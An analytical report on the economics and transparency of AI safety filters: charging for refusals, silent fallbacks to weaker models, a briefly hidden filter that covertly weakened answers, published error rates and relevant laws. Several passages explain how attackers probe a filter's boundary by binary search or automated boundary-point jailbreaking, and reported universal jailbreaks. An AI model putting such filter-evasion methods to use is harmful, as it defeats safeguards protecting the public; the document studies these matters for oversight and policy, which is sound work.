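| By the token, input charged | Blocks | 5¢ | 2.5¢ | +2.5¢ | 12.5% higher |
| By the token, input charged | Falls back, first turn | 5¢ | 5¢ | 0 | no change |
| By the token, input and partial output charged | Stops halfway, then falls back | 5¢ | 6.25¢ | −1.25¢ | 6% lower |

When subscribers pay a flat fee, blocking a request saves the provider the cost of any output the model would still have generated. Falling back to Opus saves nothing on the first turn, because two models process the same input. The saving begins only when later turns go straight to Opus. A usage cap weakens the provider's incentive to filter, since a heavy subscriber will use the same weekly allowance on other requests.

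The largest effect in the table, by contrast, gives a provider a reason to let more harm through. When a provider charges by the token but doesn't charge for refusals, each block costs it the 5 cents it would have earned and the 2.5 cents it spent on reading the input.

Charging for the input reduces the provider's loss from a refusal, and adding a fallback can turn it into a gain. The customer then pays for Fable to read the request and for Opus to read and answer it. If both models have the same profit margin and Opus costs half as much, the provider earns more when Fable refuses than when it answers, as long as the input costs more than the output. The exchanges that Anthropic sampled from Claude.ai for its 2025 classifiers averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At Fable 5's prices and without caching, an exchange of that size costs the customer 22 cents if Fable answers,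 and 31 cents if Fable charges for the input but refuses and Opus answers instead. If the conversation continues on Opus, though, each later turn brings in about 11 cents less than it would have on Fable, so the provider loses the gain after one more turn.

A shortage of machines gives every provider more reason to filter strictly. When all machines are busy, the provider could sell the computing that one request uses to another customer at full list price. A block therefore saves a flat-fee provider 5 cents instead of 2.5, and costs a provider that doesn't charge for refusals 5 cents instead of 7.5.

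If a wrong action costs the setter $2 instead of 20 cents, the percentages in the last column fall to a tenth.

### What Anthropic charges

Anthropic has changed its rule since it launched Fable 5. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers at launch that Anthropic did not charge for the input when a filter blocked a request before any output. The rule covered all of its production models. By the autumn, Anthropic was charging for such refusals when they came from any of three filters:

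- the biology filter;
- the filter for requests that could help develop competing AI models;
- the filter for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation.

Refusals are still free when the cybersecurity filter or the filter for other harms blocks a request before any output. All refusals count against the customer's rate limits, including the free ones.

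Under the new rule, a biology customer can pay as much for a weaker model's answer as for one from Fable 5. In the earlier conversation with 100,000 cached tokens, a 2,000-token reply from Fable 5 costs 20 cents. Under the June rule, a refusal followed by a reply from Opus 4.8 cost 10 cents. Under the autumn rule it costs 20 cents, because the customer also pays 10 cents for Fable to read the conversation and refuse. With server-side fallback, the customer usually pays that extra 10 cents only once, because later turns skip Fable.

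The reasoning filter can cost customers more, because Anthropic recommends no fallback for it and they get no answer. Developers can trigger it by accident, for example with an output format that has a field called "reasoning". If an application sent 10,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each with that format and the filter refused them all, the developer would owe $500 at Fable 5's prices.

#### Anthropic's reasons for the charge

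Anthropic says it charges for these refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the three filters because it measured "low volumes of false positives" for them as of September 2026.

The charge would deter attacks that bury a request in a long text more than it would deter short ones. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme made about 198,000 attempts on one version of its weapons filter. If each attempt had used 1,000 input tokens and the filter had refused them all, the bill at Fable 5's prices would have been about $2,000, far below the $35,000 on offer. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, it would have been about $200,000. The charge does not deter an attacker who uses a stolen account.

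A filter can also produce few false positives overall and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If it flags 100 requests in a million and 80 of them are harmless, four out of five of the refusals users pay for are mistakes. And if Anthropic used its August definition of a false positive, which leaves out dual-use biology, a vaccine researcher can pay for a refusal that isn't counted as a false positive.

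Anthropic's choice of which filter refusals to charge for fits its explanation better than it fits an attempt to raise revenue. Charging for the cybersecurity filter's refusals would probably have brought in more money, because that filter fires on ordinary coding, but Anthropic left them free. The measurements behind the biology charge date from after August, by which time Anthropic had cut most of that filter's fallbacks. A company that wanted to profit from wrong blocks would have started charging in June, when there were far more of them.

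#### Stopped responses and fallback credits

Anthropic charges for the input and partial output of a stopped response, whichever filter stopped it. Customers who stream the response see the partial text, but those who wait for the complete response pay for it without seeing it. In the table's example, a stop halfway through costs such a customer 7.5 cents, and a full answer from Opus brings the total to 12.5 cents. An uninterrupted answer from the better model would have cost 10 cents.

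Anthropic's credit for fallbacks covers only the cost of rebuilding the cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing text to a cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the cache lasts, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. With the credit, the customer pays the reading price to rebuild the cache. For 100,000 tokens on Opus 4.8, the customer pays 5 cents instead of at least 62.5 cents.

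Anthropic applies the credit automatically for customers who use its server-side fallback or its software library. Customers who write their own retry code have to claim it with a token, which Anthropic says expires five minutes after the refusal. A business that reviews each refusal by hand before retrying will often miss that deadline and pay full price for a model switch that Anthropic's filter made necessary. Batch requests and refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5 carry no credit.

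### What other suppliers charge

AWS charges for each kind of check a customer switches on, and customers choose the settings, so its prices can influence their choices. A business that runs a free support chatbot earns nothing directly from an answer, so blocking an input saves it the price of the model, but blocking an output saves nothing because it has already paid for the answer and both checks. The business therefore has a financial reason to filter inputs strictly and leave outputs alone, although harmful content may be easier to recognise in the output. AWS loses revenue when an input is blocked, since it can't charge for the model or for checking a response.

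Microsoft's rule on charging for filtered requests in its Azure cloud has become less specific. In April 2026, Microsoft wrote in its cost guide for Foundry, the service through which it sells AI models, that it charged for any request it had processed, even if the customer received only a content filter error. By May, it had changed that sentence to say that charges depend on whether "billable processing occurred" and on how the particular meter works. The guide now advises customers to treat the invoice as the source of truth and no longer gives a rule for predicting what a blocked request will cost.

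Google's rules don't make clear whether customers pay when a filter blocks a prompt. Google doesn't charge for requests to its Gemini API that fail with a 400 or 500 error, though they count against the customer's quota. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* says customers pay only for requests that return the code for success. When a filter blocks a prompt, Google Cloud returns a response with information about the block but no answer. If that response carries the success code, as Anthropic's refusals do, neither rule makes it free. One developer asked about this on Google's forum in *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a thread about a video model, after finding no explicit answer in the guidelines.

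Another developer complained on a Google forum that Google had moved the cost of safety onto its customers (*Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*). According to the post, Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts for free, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a hidden safety instruction, reasons about the request and writes a refusal, and the customer pays for every token. This is one user's account, and Google had not replied to it. If it is accurate, Google now earns revenue from refusals, whereas it used to lose a sale each time it blocked a prompt.

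OpenAI is the least clear about charging. It describes the error customers receive when its cybersecurity checks stop a request, which can happen partway through a response, but gives no rule for charging. OpenAI may also hold back a response while it runs more checks. If the response fails them, the user sees no tokens and can't tell whether the model had already done some of the computation. In *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, a customer reports a bill of more than $100 for requests that OpenAI had rejected as invalid prompts. The complaint is unconfirmed, but with a published rule the customer could have checked whether the charge was a mistake.

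The pricing of standalone filters gives suppliers little reason to prefer one threshold over another. Microsoft charges for its text filter by the amount of text a customer submits, in units of up to 1,000 characters, so it earns the same whether the filter flags the text or passes it. OpenAI's moderation service is free, according to the company's *Safety best practices*.

### Motives that companies have stated

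One of Anthropic's stated motives for filtering strictly is commercial. It says its filter for AI development covers requests that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. In the threshold rule, H, the loss from a harmful answer, then includes business that Anthropic might lose to a rival. The public doesn't suffer that loss and might gain from the competition. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also set off this filter, and the people doing that work have paid for the refusals since the autumn. An auditor should judge this filter separately from the biology filter, because evidence about weapons cannot justify its threshold.

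Anthropic's other stated motives for strictness are safety and an earlier launch. Launching earlier also brings in revenue sooner, so that motive is partly commercial, even though Anthropic presents it as a benefit to users. Government pressure for the stricter July classifier is well documented.

Anthropic presented the looser filters of Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback, which shows that complaints can change a filter's threshold. That doesn't make the change unsafe, since many of the complaints were about real mistakes.

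OpenAI's limits on what reaches its reasoning monitor are the clearest documented case of computing costs leading a company to check less. This counts against the suspicion that companies over-filter to save money, because saving money here means that more harmful requests go without a full inspection. The decision may well be right, but it accepts some missed harm.

### Motives that outsiders have to infer

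Other motives can be inferred from companies' incentives, but no public statement or internal record shows that a company acted on them. One such motive is to save computing by flagging more requests. Anthropic had this motive in June 2026 because it charged subscribers a flat fee and was short of capacity.

Liability might also lead a company to block too much, if it fears a lawsuit from the victims of an attack more than one from a user whose question it refused. This fear would have the same effect on the threshold as real concern for the victims, because both raise H. Only records of how the company estimated H could distinguish the two.

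The suspicion that companies protect revenue by missing harm is also an inference, but the way they learn about their errors gives it some support. Blocked customers notice at once and can complain, while attackers who get an answer don't report it. OpenAI asks users whose clearly benign requests it repeatedly blocks to send the exact message, the time and the request ID, giving its staff specific cases to fix. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring of internal coding agents misses misbehaviour on real, open-ended traffic. If there is a similar gap for customers' traffic, a team that responds honestly to the errors it can see will tend to loosen the filter, even if nobody puts revenue ahead of safety.

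The company that wants to sell the model may also make the final judgement on missed harm. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute could not properly test that version. OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it stood to gain from a favourable verdict on its own fix, though this is not evidence that the verdict was wrong.

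Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, told TIME that even labs that want to put safety before economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". His remark carries some weight because he has seen such decisions from the inside, but it is about AI labs in general and doesn't show which way a particular filter's threshold would move.

### Why the incentives may have little effect

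The money at stake is sometimes too small to matter. Suppose a filter refuses 0.1% of a service's requests, the service still charges for the input of those requests, and input makes up half of the usual price. Compared with free refusals, the charge adds about 0.05% to revenue, or $500,000 on $1 billion. Losing one large customer over wrongly blocked requests could cost more. This argument is weaker for a broad filter with a cheap fallback, which could save the $20 million worked out earlier.

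Competition between providers also limits over-blocking. The engineer who turned to a freely available model when Claude Code stopped a security check shows how easily a customer can leave. A provider that blocked harmless work to save computing would lose the customers who noticed, and programmers notice quickly. But competition also makes under-blocking worse, because customers reward a provider for refusing less and most of them will never meet the people harmed by requests it should have refused.

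Concern for its reputation should discourage a company from both errors, because users resent wrong blocks and a disaster traced to its model would do the company lasting damage. That concern works much better against errors people can see. When an attack succeeds, investigators may never learn which model helped, or whether a stricter threshold would have stopped the request. The suspension of Fable 5 in June gives every provider a reason to fear publicity about its filter's failures. That fear encourages strict filters, but it could also encourage a company to keep quiet about misses it finds itself.

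These replies make it unlikely that computing costs drive the threshold of a narrow filter, but they leave the question open for broad filters on flat-fee plans. An auditor could test for the effect by sending identical harmless requests through flat-fee and pay-per-token accounts and counting the flags. A provider that filters for safety has little reason to treat the two accounts differently, but one that filters to save computing would be stricter with flat-fee subscribers, because only their blocked answers save it money. If subscribers got noticeably more flags, the provider would need to explain why, and it might have a good explanation, such as weaker identity checks on subscribers.

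## Telling users that a filter has acted

An auditor can count flags on two kinds of account only if the provider shows when its filter has fired. A user will almost certainly notice a block, but after a fallback the user still gets a complete answer, and nothing in the text shows that a weaker model wrote it. Without a notice, the user doesn't know there is a decision to appeal and can't tell whether a safety filter acted, the provider switched models to save computing, or the usual model did badly.

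### How hard a silent switch is to detect

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how fallbacks can distort a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable's filters fired in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. If the fallbacks explain the whole gap between Mythos and Fable, they lowered the success rate in those trials by about 18 percentage points. A tester who didn't know about the fallbacks would conclude that Fable 5 was slightly worse at coding in general.

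The scores alone would not reveal the fallback, but a notice reveals it in a single trial. If the trials are independent, a tester needs about 1,400 trials on each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point gap in scores, and Anthropic ran 445.

People who only want to get their work done face the same doubt. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) is written from the perspective of a developer who trained a custom ranking model for a small travel app. If Claude gives a bad answer about such a model, the developer can't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction applied. A developer who guesses wrong may spend days on a problem that another supplier's model would have solved.

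### ChatGPT and GPT-4o, September 2025

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reported that ChatGPT was sending sensitive or emotional messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, and that users could not turn this off. Nick Turley, OpenAI's vice president for ChatGPT, replied that the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time, and that users can ask ChatGPT which model is active. OpenAI had already announced that it might move such conversations to a reasoning model or to GPT-5.

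The announcement described the general policy but didn't show users which of their messages it affected. Naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch, and they would have to ask after every reply. Switches to a reasoning model probably used more computing, because such models write extra tokens before they answer. So this episode doesn't look like a disguised attempt to cut computing costs, but users had no way to check.

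### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) describes this coding model as the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it activated the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A week later, a subscriber to the Pro plan noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and posted the result on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A log entry from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. According to a follow-up comment, the rerouting came back after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

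In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes OpenAI's explanation that its cybersecurity checks caused the rerouting. OpenAI said it planned to add notices to every version of Codex, with a link to its programme for verified users. Developers using the API would get an error with the code "cyber_policy" if OpenAI temporarily revoked their access.

Neither thread shows how many people OpenAI rerouted or how many of them it had flagged by mistake. The user who quoted the explanation blamed false triggers and also suspected that OpenAI was testing different models on its subscribers. The log included the model's name but not the reason for the switch, so it was impossible to tell from the log whether the cause was a mistaken flag, a deliberate experiment or an attempt to save computing on a flat-fee plan.

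By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) was advising users who suspected a false positive to run a short command that prints the name of the model answering them.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Users learned about Fable 5's hidden filter from the 319-page system card, not from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's June 9 launch post listed only the visible filters. The hidden filter covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them.

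*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. When this filter fired, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. It could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activations, or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. The system card's section on model welfare adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. A user would probably have taken these for ordinary mistakes.

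The hidden filter saved Anthropic little or no computing because Fable 5 itself still wrote the answer. That makes it a poor example of a cost saving disguised as a safety measure, even though it was the most secret of these changes. Customers still had reason to complain about money, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports their concern that they had spent tokens on a model that didn't do what they expected.

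Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the filter within two days. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company decided to make the filter visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11 it revised the system card. The restriction stayed in place, but requests that set off the filter would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal.

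#### How much traffic the hidden filter affected

The original system card estimated that the hidden filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05%, probably a copying error, since it credits Fortune and Goldman's article there gives 0.03%. Noqta also confuses the hidden filter with the visible ones. It lists the word "cancer", which was flagged as a biosecurity risk, as an input that triggered a silent fallback, but the biology filter notified users.

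Even the correct figure is easy to misread. It was a forecast for the hidden version and does not appear in the revised passage on these filters. It is also a share of traffic, though Ready quotes it as a share of developers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would have weakened about 30% of what they sent. If each sent ten times as much as the average customer, the filter would still have weakened about 3%.

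### The argument for hiding a filter

Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation. Users can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. Anthropic could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. It warned that a visible filter would be easier to work around, so users would get more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

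The technical part of this argument is sound. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from innocent to blatant, and wants the most blatant one that gets through. If the filter shows each flag, the attacker can halve the range with every attempt and finish in about 10 attempts. If the filter only weakens the answer, and the attacker needs 50 test tasks each time to notice the difference, the search takes about 500 tasks.

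Attackers can automate such a search. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. The method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

A provider that shows users its flags should expect attackers to find the filter's boundary, so it needs a wider safety margin, which produces more false positives. Ordinary users also learn to avoid the boundary. Vaughan advises people whom Codex has wrongly flagged to reword anything that sounds related to security, and an attacker can follow the same advice.

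The extra false positives may not have lasted long. By September, Anthropic listed the AI-development filter among those with few false positives, so by its own measure it needed about three months at most to make the visible filter precise. The number of false positives doesn't show how well the filter resists attackers, so this is only a partial answer to the argument for secrecy.

### What the critics replied

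*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that if hiding a filter makes it more robust, Anthropic could also have hidden its cybersecurity and biology filters, since misuse in those areas seems more serious. Anthropic's wish to launch quickly with few false positives doesn't explain why it hid the AI research filter but not the other two. That wish applied at least as strongly to biology, where the broad visible filter caught elementary questions. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asks why Anthropic didn't simply use a visible classifier for AI research as well.

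Critics also disagreed about whom the secrecy would fool. Zvi reports that Anthropic was mainly targeting foreign adversaries, on whom terms of service and account bans have almost no effect. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* replied that a state would learn to recognise the weakened answers after studying the pattern for a few hours. Another doubted this because an outsider who has never seen the full model has nothing to compare the answers with. A few hours is probably too optimistic, since detecting a modest drop in quality takes many trials. But a large laboratory, unlike a student, can pay for thousands of trials, so secrecy probably slows a determined rival and completely fools small users.

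When flags are hidden, users also can't report false positives, so the provider loses both information about its mistakes and pressure to fix them. The provider could also widen the filter without anyone outside noticing. Users therefore could not have tested Anthropic's expectation of very few false positives. In a comment on the visible version, one reader described being switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during an analysis of possibly incorrect mathematics in a published paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

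Zvi's main objection to a hidden filter is that it leads users to doubt many answers it didn't change. In a service with 1,000,000 requests, a hidden filter that fires on 0.03% weakens 300 answers, but if users come to suspect sabotage in 3% of cases, they distrust 30,000. Zvi would rather have a visible filter that fires ten times as often, on 3,000 requests, because those users know it has acted and still get an answer from Opus. The 3% is Zvi's illustration, not a measurement, but the argument holds for any figure well above the visible filter's firing rate of 0.3%.

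#### The effect on competitors

The filter also hindered Anthropic's competitors. Lambert called it a mixture of reasonable safety policy and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected in Goldman's report that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. He thought this advances the frontier anyway and worsens the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

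Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Zvi accepts that the company may have had both safety and commercial motives and considers both legitimate. But neither motive required secrecy. A competitor who gets a refusal can go to another supplier at once, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may act on it and also lose time. The hidden filter could therefore harm a rival, or an academic misidentified as one, more than an open refusal would.

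Making the filter visible removed that extra damage but left the restriction on competitors. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with a quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust.

### What providers show users now

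| Product | What the provider shows | Does it switch models automatically? | Where to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | A notice naming the model that answered | Yes | Thumbs-down on the fallback |
| Claude API | A refusal code, usually with the filter's category | Only if the developer asks for it | Safeguard appeal form |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | A notice that an additional check is running | No, the user can choose a faster model | Thumbs-down or OpenAI Support |

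OpenAI's notice concerns the additional safety checks that can delay an answer. The company promises on its help page that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", meaning the button that retries a request with the faster model Luna. The promise covers only that button, so it wouldn't rule out a separate automatic system like the one that rerouted users in February.

The newer notices in Codex also contain less information than the older ones, which some versions still use. An older notice tells users that their conversations have been flagged several times for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. The newer one mentions only "additional safety checks" and doesn't specify the type of risk or whether the current request or recent account activity caused the check. Users who knew that a single request was the cause could narrow that request, but doing so wouldn't lift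 a check on the whole account. OpenAI does explain on its help page that a notice alone doesn't mean the user has broken its rules.

Anthropic gives API developers much more detail. A refusal normally includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, though both can be empty. If the developer has turned on fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker where it took over and a record of each attempt. Later turns that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no model declined them. Software that counts only markers could therefore record one fallback in a conversation where the fallback model wrote ten answers. Anthropic tells developers to check the model's name and the usage record instead.

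Automatic fallback is off by default for developers, and leaving it off lets a tester count refusals separately from wrong answers. App users have less control. According to the system card, fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, and users can't configure it in some other interfaces. They can only change the model back afterwards.

These codes go to the developer, who may not pass them on. If a hospital builds a chatbot on Claude, a patient who asks about a virus could get an answer from Opus under the hospital's name and never learn that a filter had acted. A provider that wants its notices to reach the people affected would have to let developers use the fallback only if they pass the notices on.

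The ways to object to a filter's decision mostly collect feedback. When Anthropic listed them in June, including a feedback command in Claude Code, it said users' reports would help it tune the classifiers, but it did not promise to decide individual cases or reply by a deadline. A biologist who objects may help others who later ask the same question, but objecting doesn't get that biologist an answer.

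### What a sufficient notice would contain

A sufficient notice can be short. This invented one would cover a fallback in an application that charges by the token:

> Claude Opus 4.8 wrote this answer instead of Fable 5 because the biology filter flagged your last message. Opus will also answer your messages for about the next hour. You paid Fable's price for reading your message and Opus's price for the answer. You can appeal using the request number below, and we will reply within two days.

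The most important part of the notice is the reason for the switch, because Codex users who were given only the model's name in February couldn't tell why it had changed. If the provider had switched models because it was short of machines, it would have to say so. A combined message such as "high demand or safety" would let it present a cost saving as a safety measure. If an account's recent activity had set off the filter, the notice should mention that too, so that the user doesn't waste time rewording a harmless request.

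The notice should leave out the filter's score, the threshold and the words that raised the score. An attacker who sees the score can tell after each attempt whether rewording the request helped, even when the filter still blocks it. Naming the category reveals much less, since most people who ask for help with malware already know they are asking about cybersecurity.

If a provider believes that even an immediate flag would help attackers too much, it could tell each customer once a day that a filter had weakened some of their answers, without identifying which. The attacker with 1,000 versions of a request would then need about ten days on one account to find the boundary, though using several accounts would shorten the search. A benign customer would know enough to appeal, but would have to recheck a whole day's work.

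## Publishing error rates and having them audited

A user learns about only one decision from a notice. Even thousands of notices wouldn't show how often a filter is wrong across a whole service, and people harmed by a request the filter missed never receive a notice. Judging a threshold requires knowing how often the filter flags harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones, and only the provider has the traffic to measure both.

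### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most useful recent figures because it includes an outside test of both kinds of error. The table compares them with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For Google, the table uses Kramár and colleagues' tests of probes for Gemini, which also measure both kinds of error but are research results rather than statistics from a live service.

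| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Relative only: lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch | 4.7% of benign biology requests on Astra | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of long ones |
| Detection rate | At or near 100% on its own cyber test | 82.9% in biology on Astra; 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cyber on GPT-5.6 | 91.4% of short attack prompts, 57.5% of disguised ones |
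| Firing rate | Under 5% of sessions in June, only relative changes since | Relative only: GPT-5.6 Sol blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier models | Missing |
| Computing overhead | About 1%, for a weapons filter on an older model | Up to 16% of all computing in some launches before October 2025 | Missing for a live service |
| Threshold | Missing | Missing; fuller safeguards report withheld | Missing, but the rule for choosing it is public |
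| Change history | Announcements with reasons, but no values | Missing for thresholds | One change of weights, with the reason |

Few of these figures can be compared across companies, because each comes from a different test. Anthropic's detection result is the hardest to use. The company reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they catch essentially all of them. A saturated test is a poor way to detect a loosened threshold. If a test has 300 harmful examples and a looser threshold doubles the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the filter will still more likely than not score 100%.

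Companies often give vague descriptions where a rate would be more useful. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's launch filters "conservatively". OpenAI uses the same word for the thresholds of a monitor that checks whether Astra exceeds the user's instructions when working as an agent. That description could fit a filter that flags 0.5% of harmless requests or one that flags 5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitor's computing cost only as "significant".

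The companies' change logs show that they can keep a dated public record. OpenAI made six entries in the log of Astra's system card in September 2026, correcting test results, clarifying the text and adding new products, but none concerns a filter's threshold. In the log of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic recorded that it had replaced the hidden filter on AI development with a visible one. That entry describes the new behaviour but doesn't give the change in the number of requests the filter catches.

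The companies can also measure rare events in live traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. From this it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method on an earlier model, half of its estimates were within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. A company that can forecast its model's violations this precisely could probably publish how often its filters fire with the same precision.

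#### Reading two error rates together

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Astra therefore missed about half as many of the marked requests as Sol, but wrongly refused almost five times as many benign ones.

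An outsider can use these figures to estimate whether Astra's safeguards are better than Sol's at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or only stricter. Suppose the scores of harmful and benign requests each follow a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves then measures how well the system separates them, wherever the threshold is. The published rates imply a distance of about 2.7 standard deviations for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, which is consistent with Astra having a stricter threshold but separating requests about equally well.

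This estimate is rough because SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as the filter's blocks, and OpenAI had also made the model itself stricter. In OpenAI's tests without filters, the model's safe handling of the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while its wrong refusals of benign ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

A stricter setting may still have been the right choice. If one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, the change blocks about 2,200 more benign requests for each additional harmful request it blocks. Under the losses assumed earlier, $2 for a wrong block and $10,000 for a harmful answer, up to 5,000 would be acceptable. The detection rate alone is not enough to make this calculation.

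OpenAI also publishes how much defensive security work Astra completes at two levels of access. With standard access, it completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real). With Daybreak Blue, the first level of verified access, it completed 92%. The underlying model is the same, so the gap is a good measure of how much legitimate work of this kind the standard safeguards stop.

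### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, has two tiers of cyber risk, and a model reaches the second when it can run cyber operations entirely by itself. The tier helps determine which safeguards Anthropic has to build, but it doesn't set the score at which a filter acts.

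SB 53 also requires a developer to describe its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, and to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer's own framework explains what counts as a substantial modification, so unless that framework covers filters, the developer can probably change a threshold without publishing anything. False positives are largely outside the law's scope because it focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

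SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk could matter more for thresholds. A provider might violate the ban if it publicly attributed a threshold to safety while its records showed that it wanted to save computing. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

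New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither New York requirement obliges developers to publish a filter's error rates.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. If auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, what they can measure will depend on what the framework promises. An auditor could test the filter's threshold against a promise to miss no more than 5%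 of a defined set of attacks and flag no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests, but would have almost nothing to measure if the developer promised only to "maintain appropriate classifiers."

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to covering filters, although companies choose whether to sign it. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Signatories agree to test whether their safeguards hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks, to report the results to the EU's AI Office, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. They publish only summaries, and may leave out material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. A regulator could therefore see a filter's detection rate that isn't public. Because the commitments concern large-scale risks, a company could probably meet them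 without counting the harmless requests its filter blocks.

The EU's Digital Services Act, written for online platforms, comes closest to requiring companies to publish both error rates. Providers of intermediary services, such as social networks, must regularly report on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by language. The Act defines moderation as dealing with content that users provide. A user's prompt might fit that definition, but a model's answer fits it badly, so the duty may not extend to most chatbot filters. The Act still shows that lawmakers can require accuracy figures without requiring a company to reveal its thresholds.

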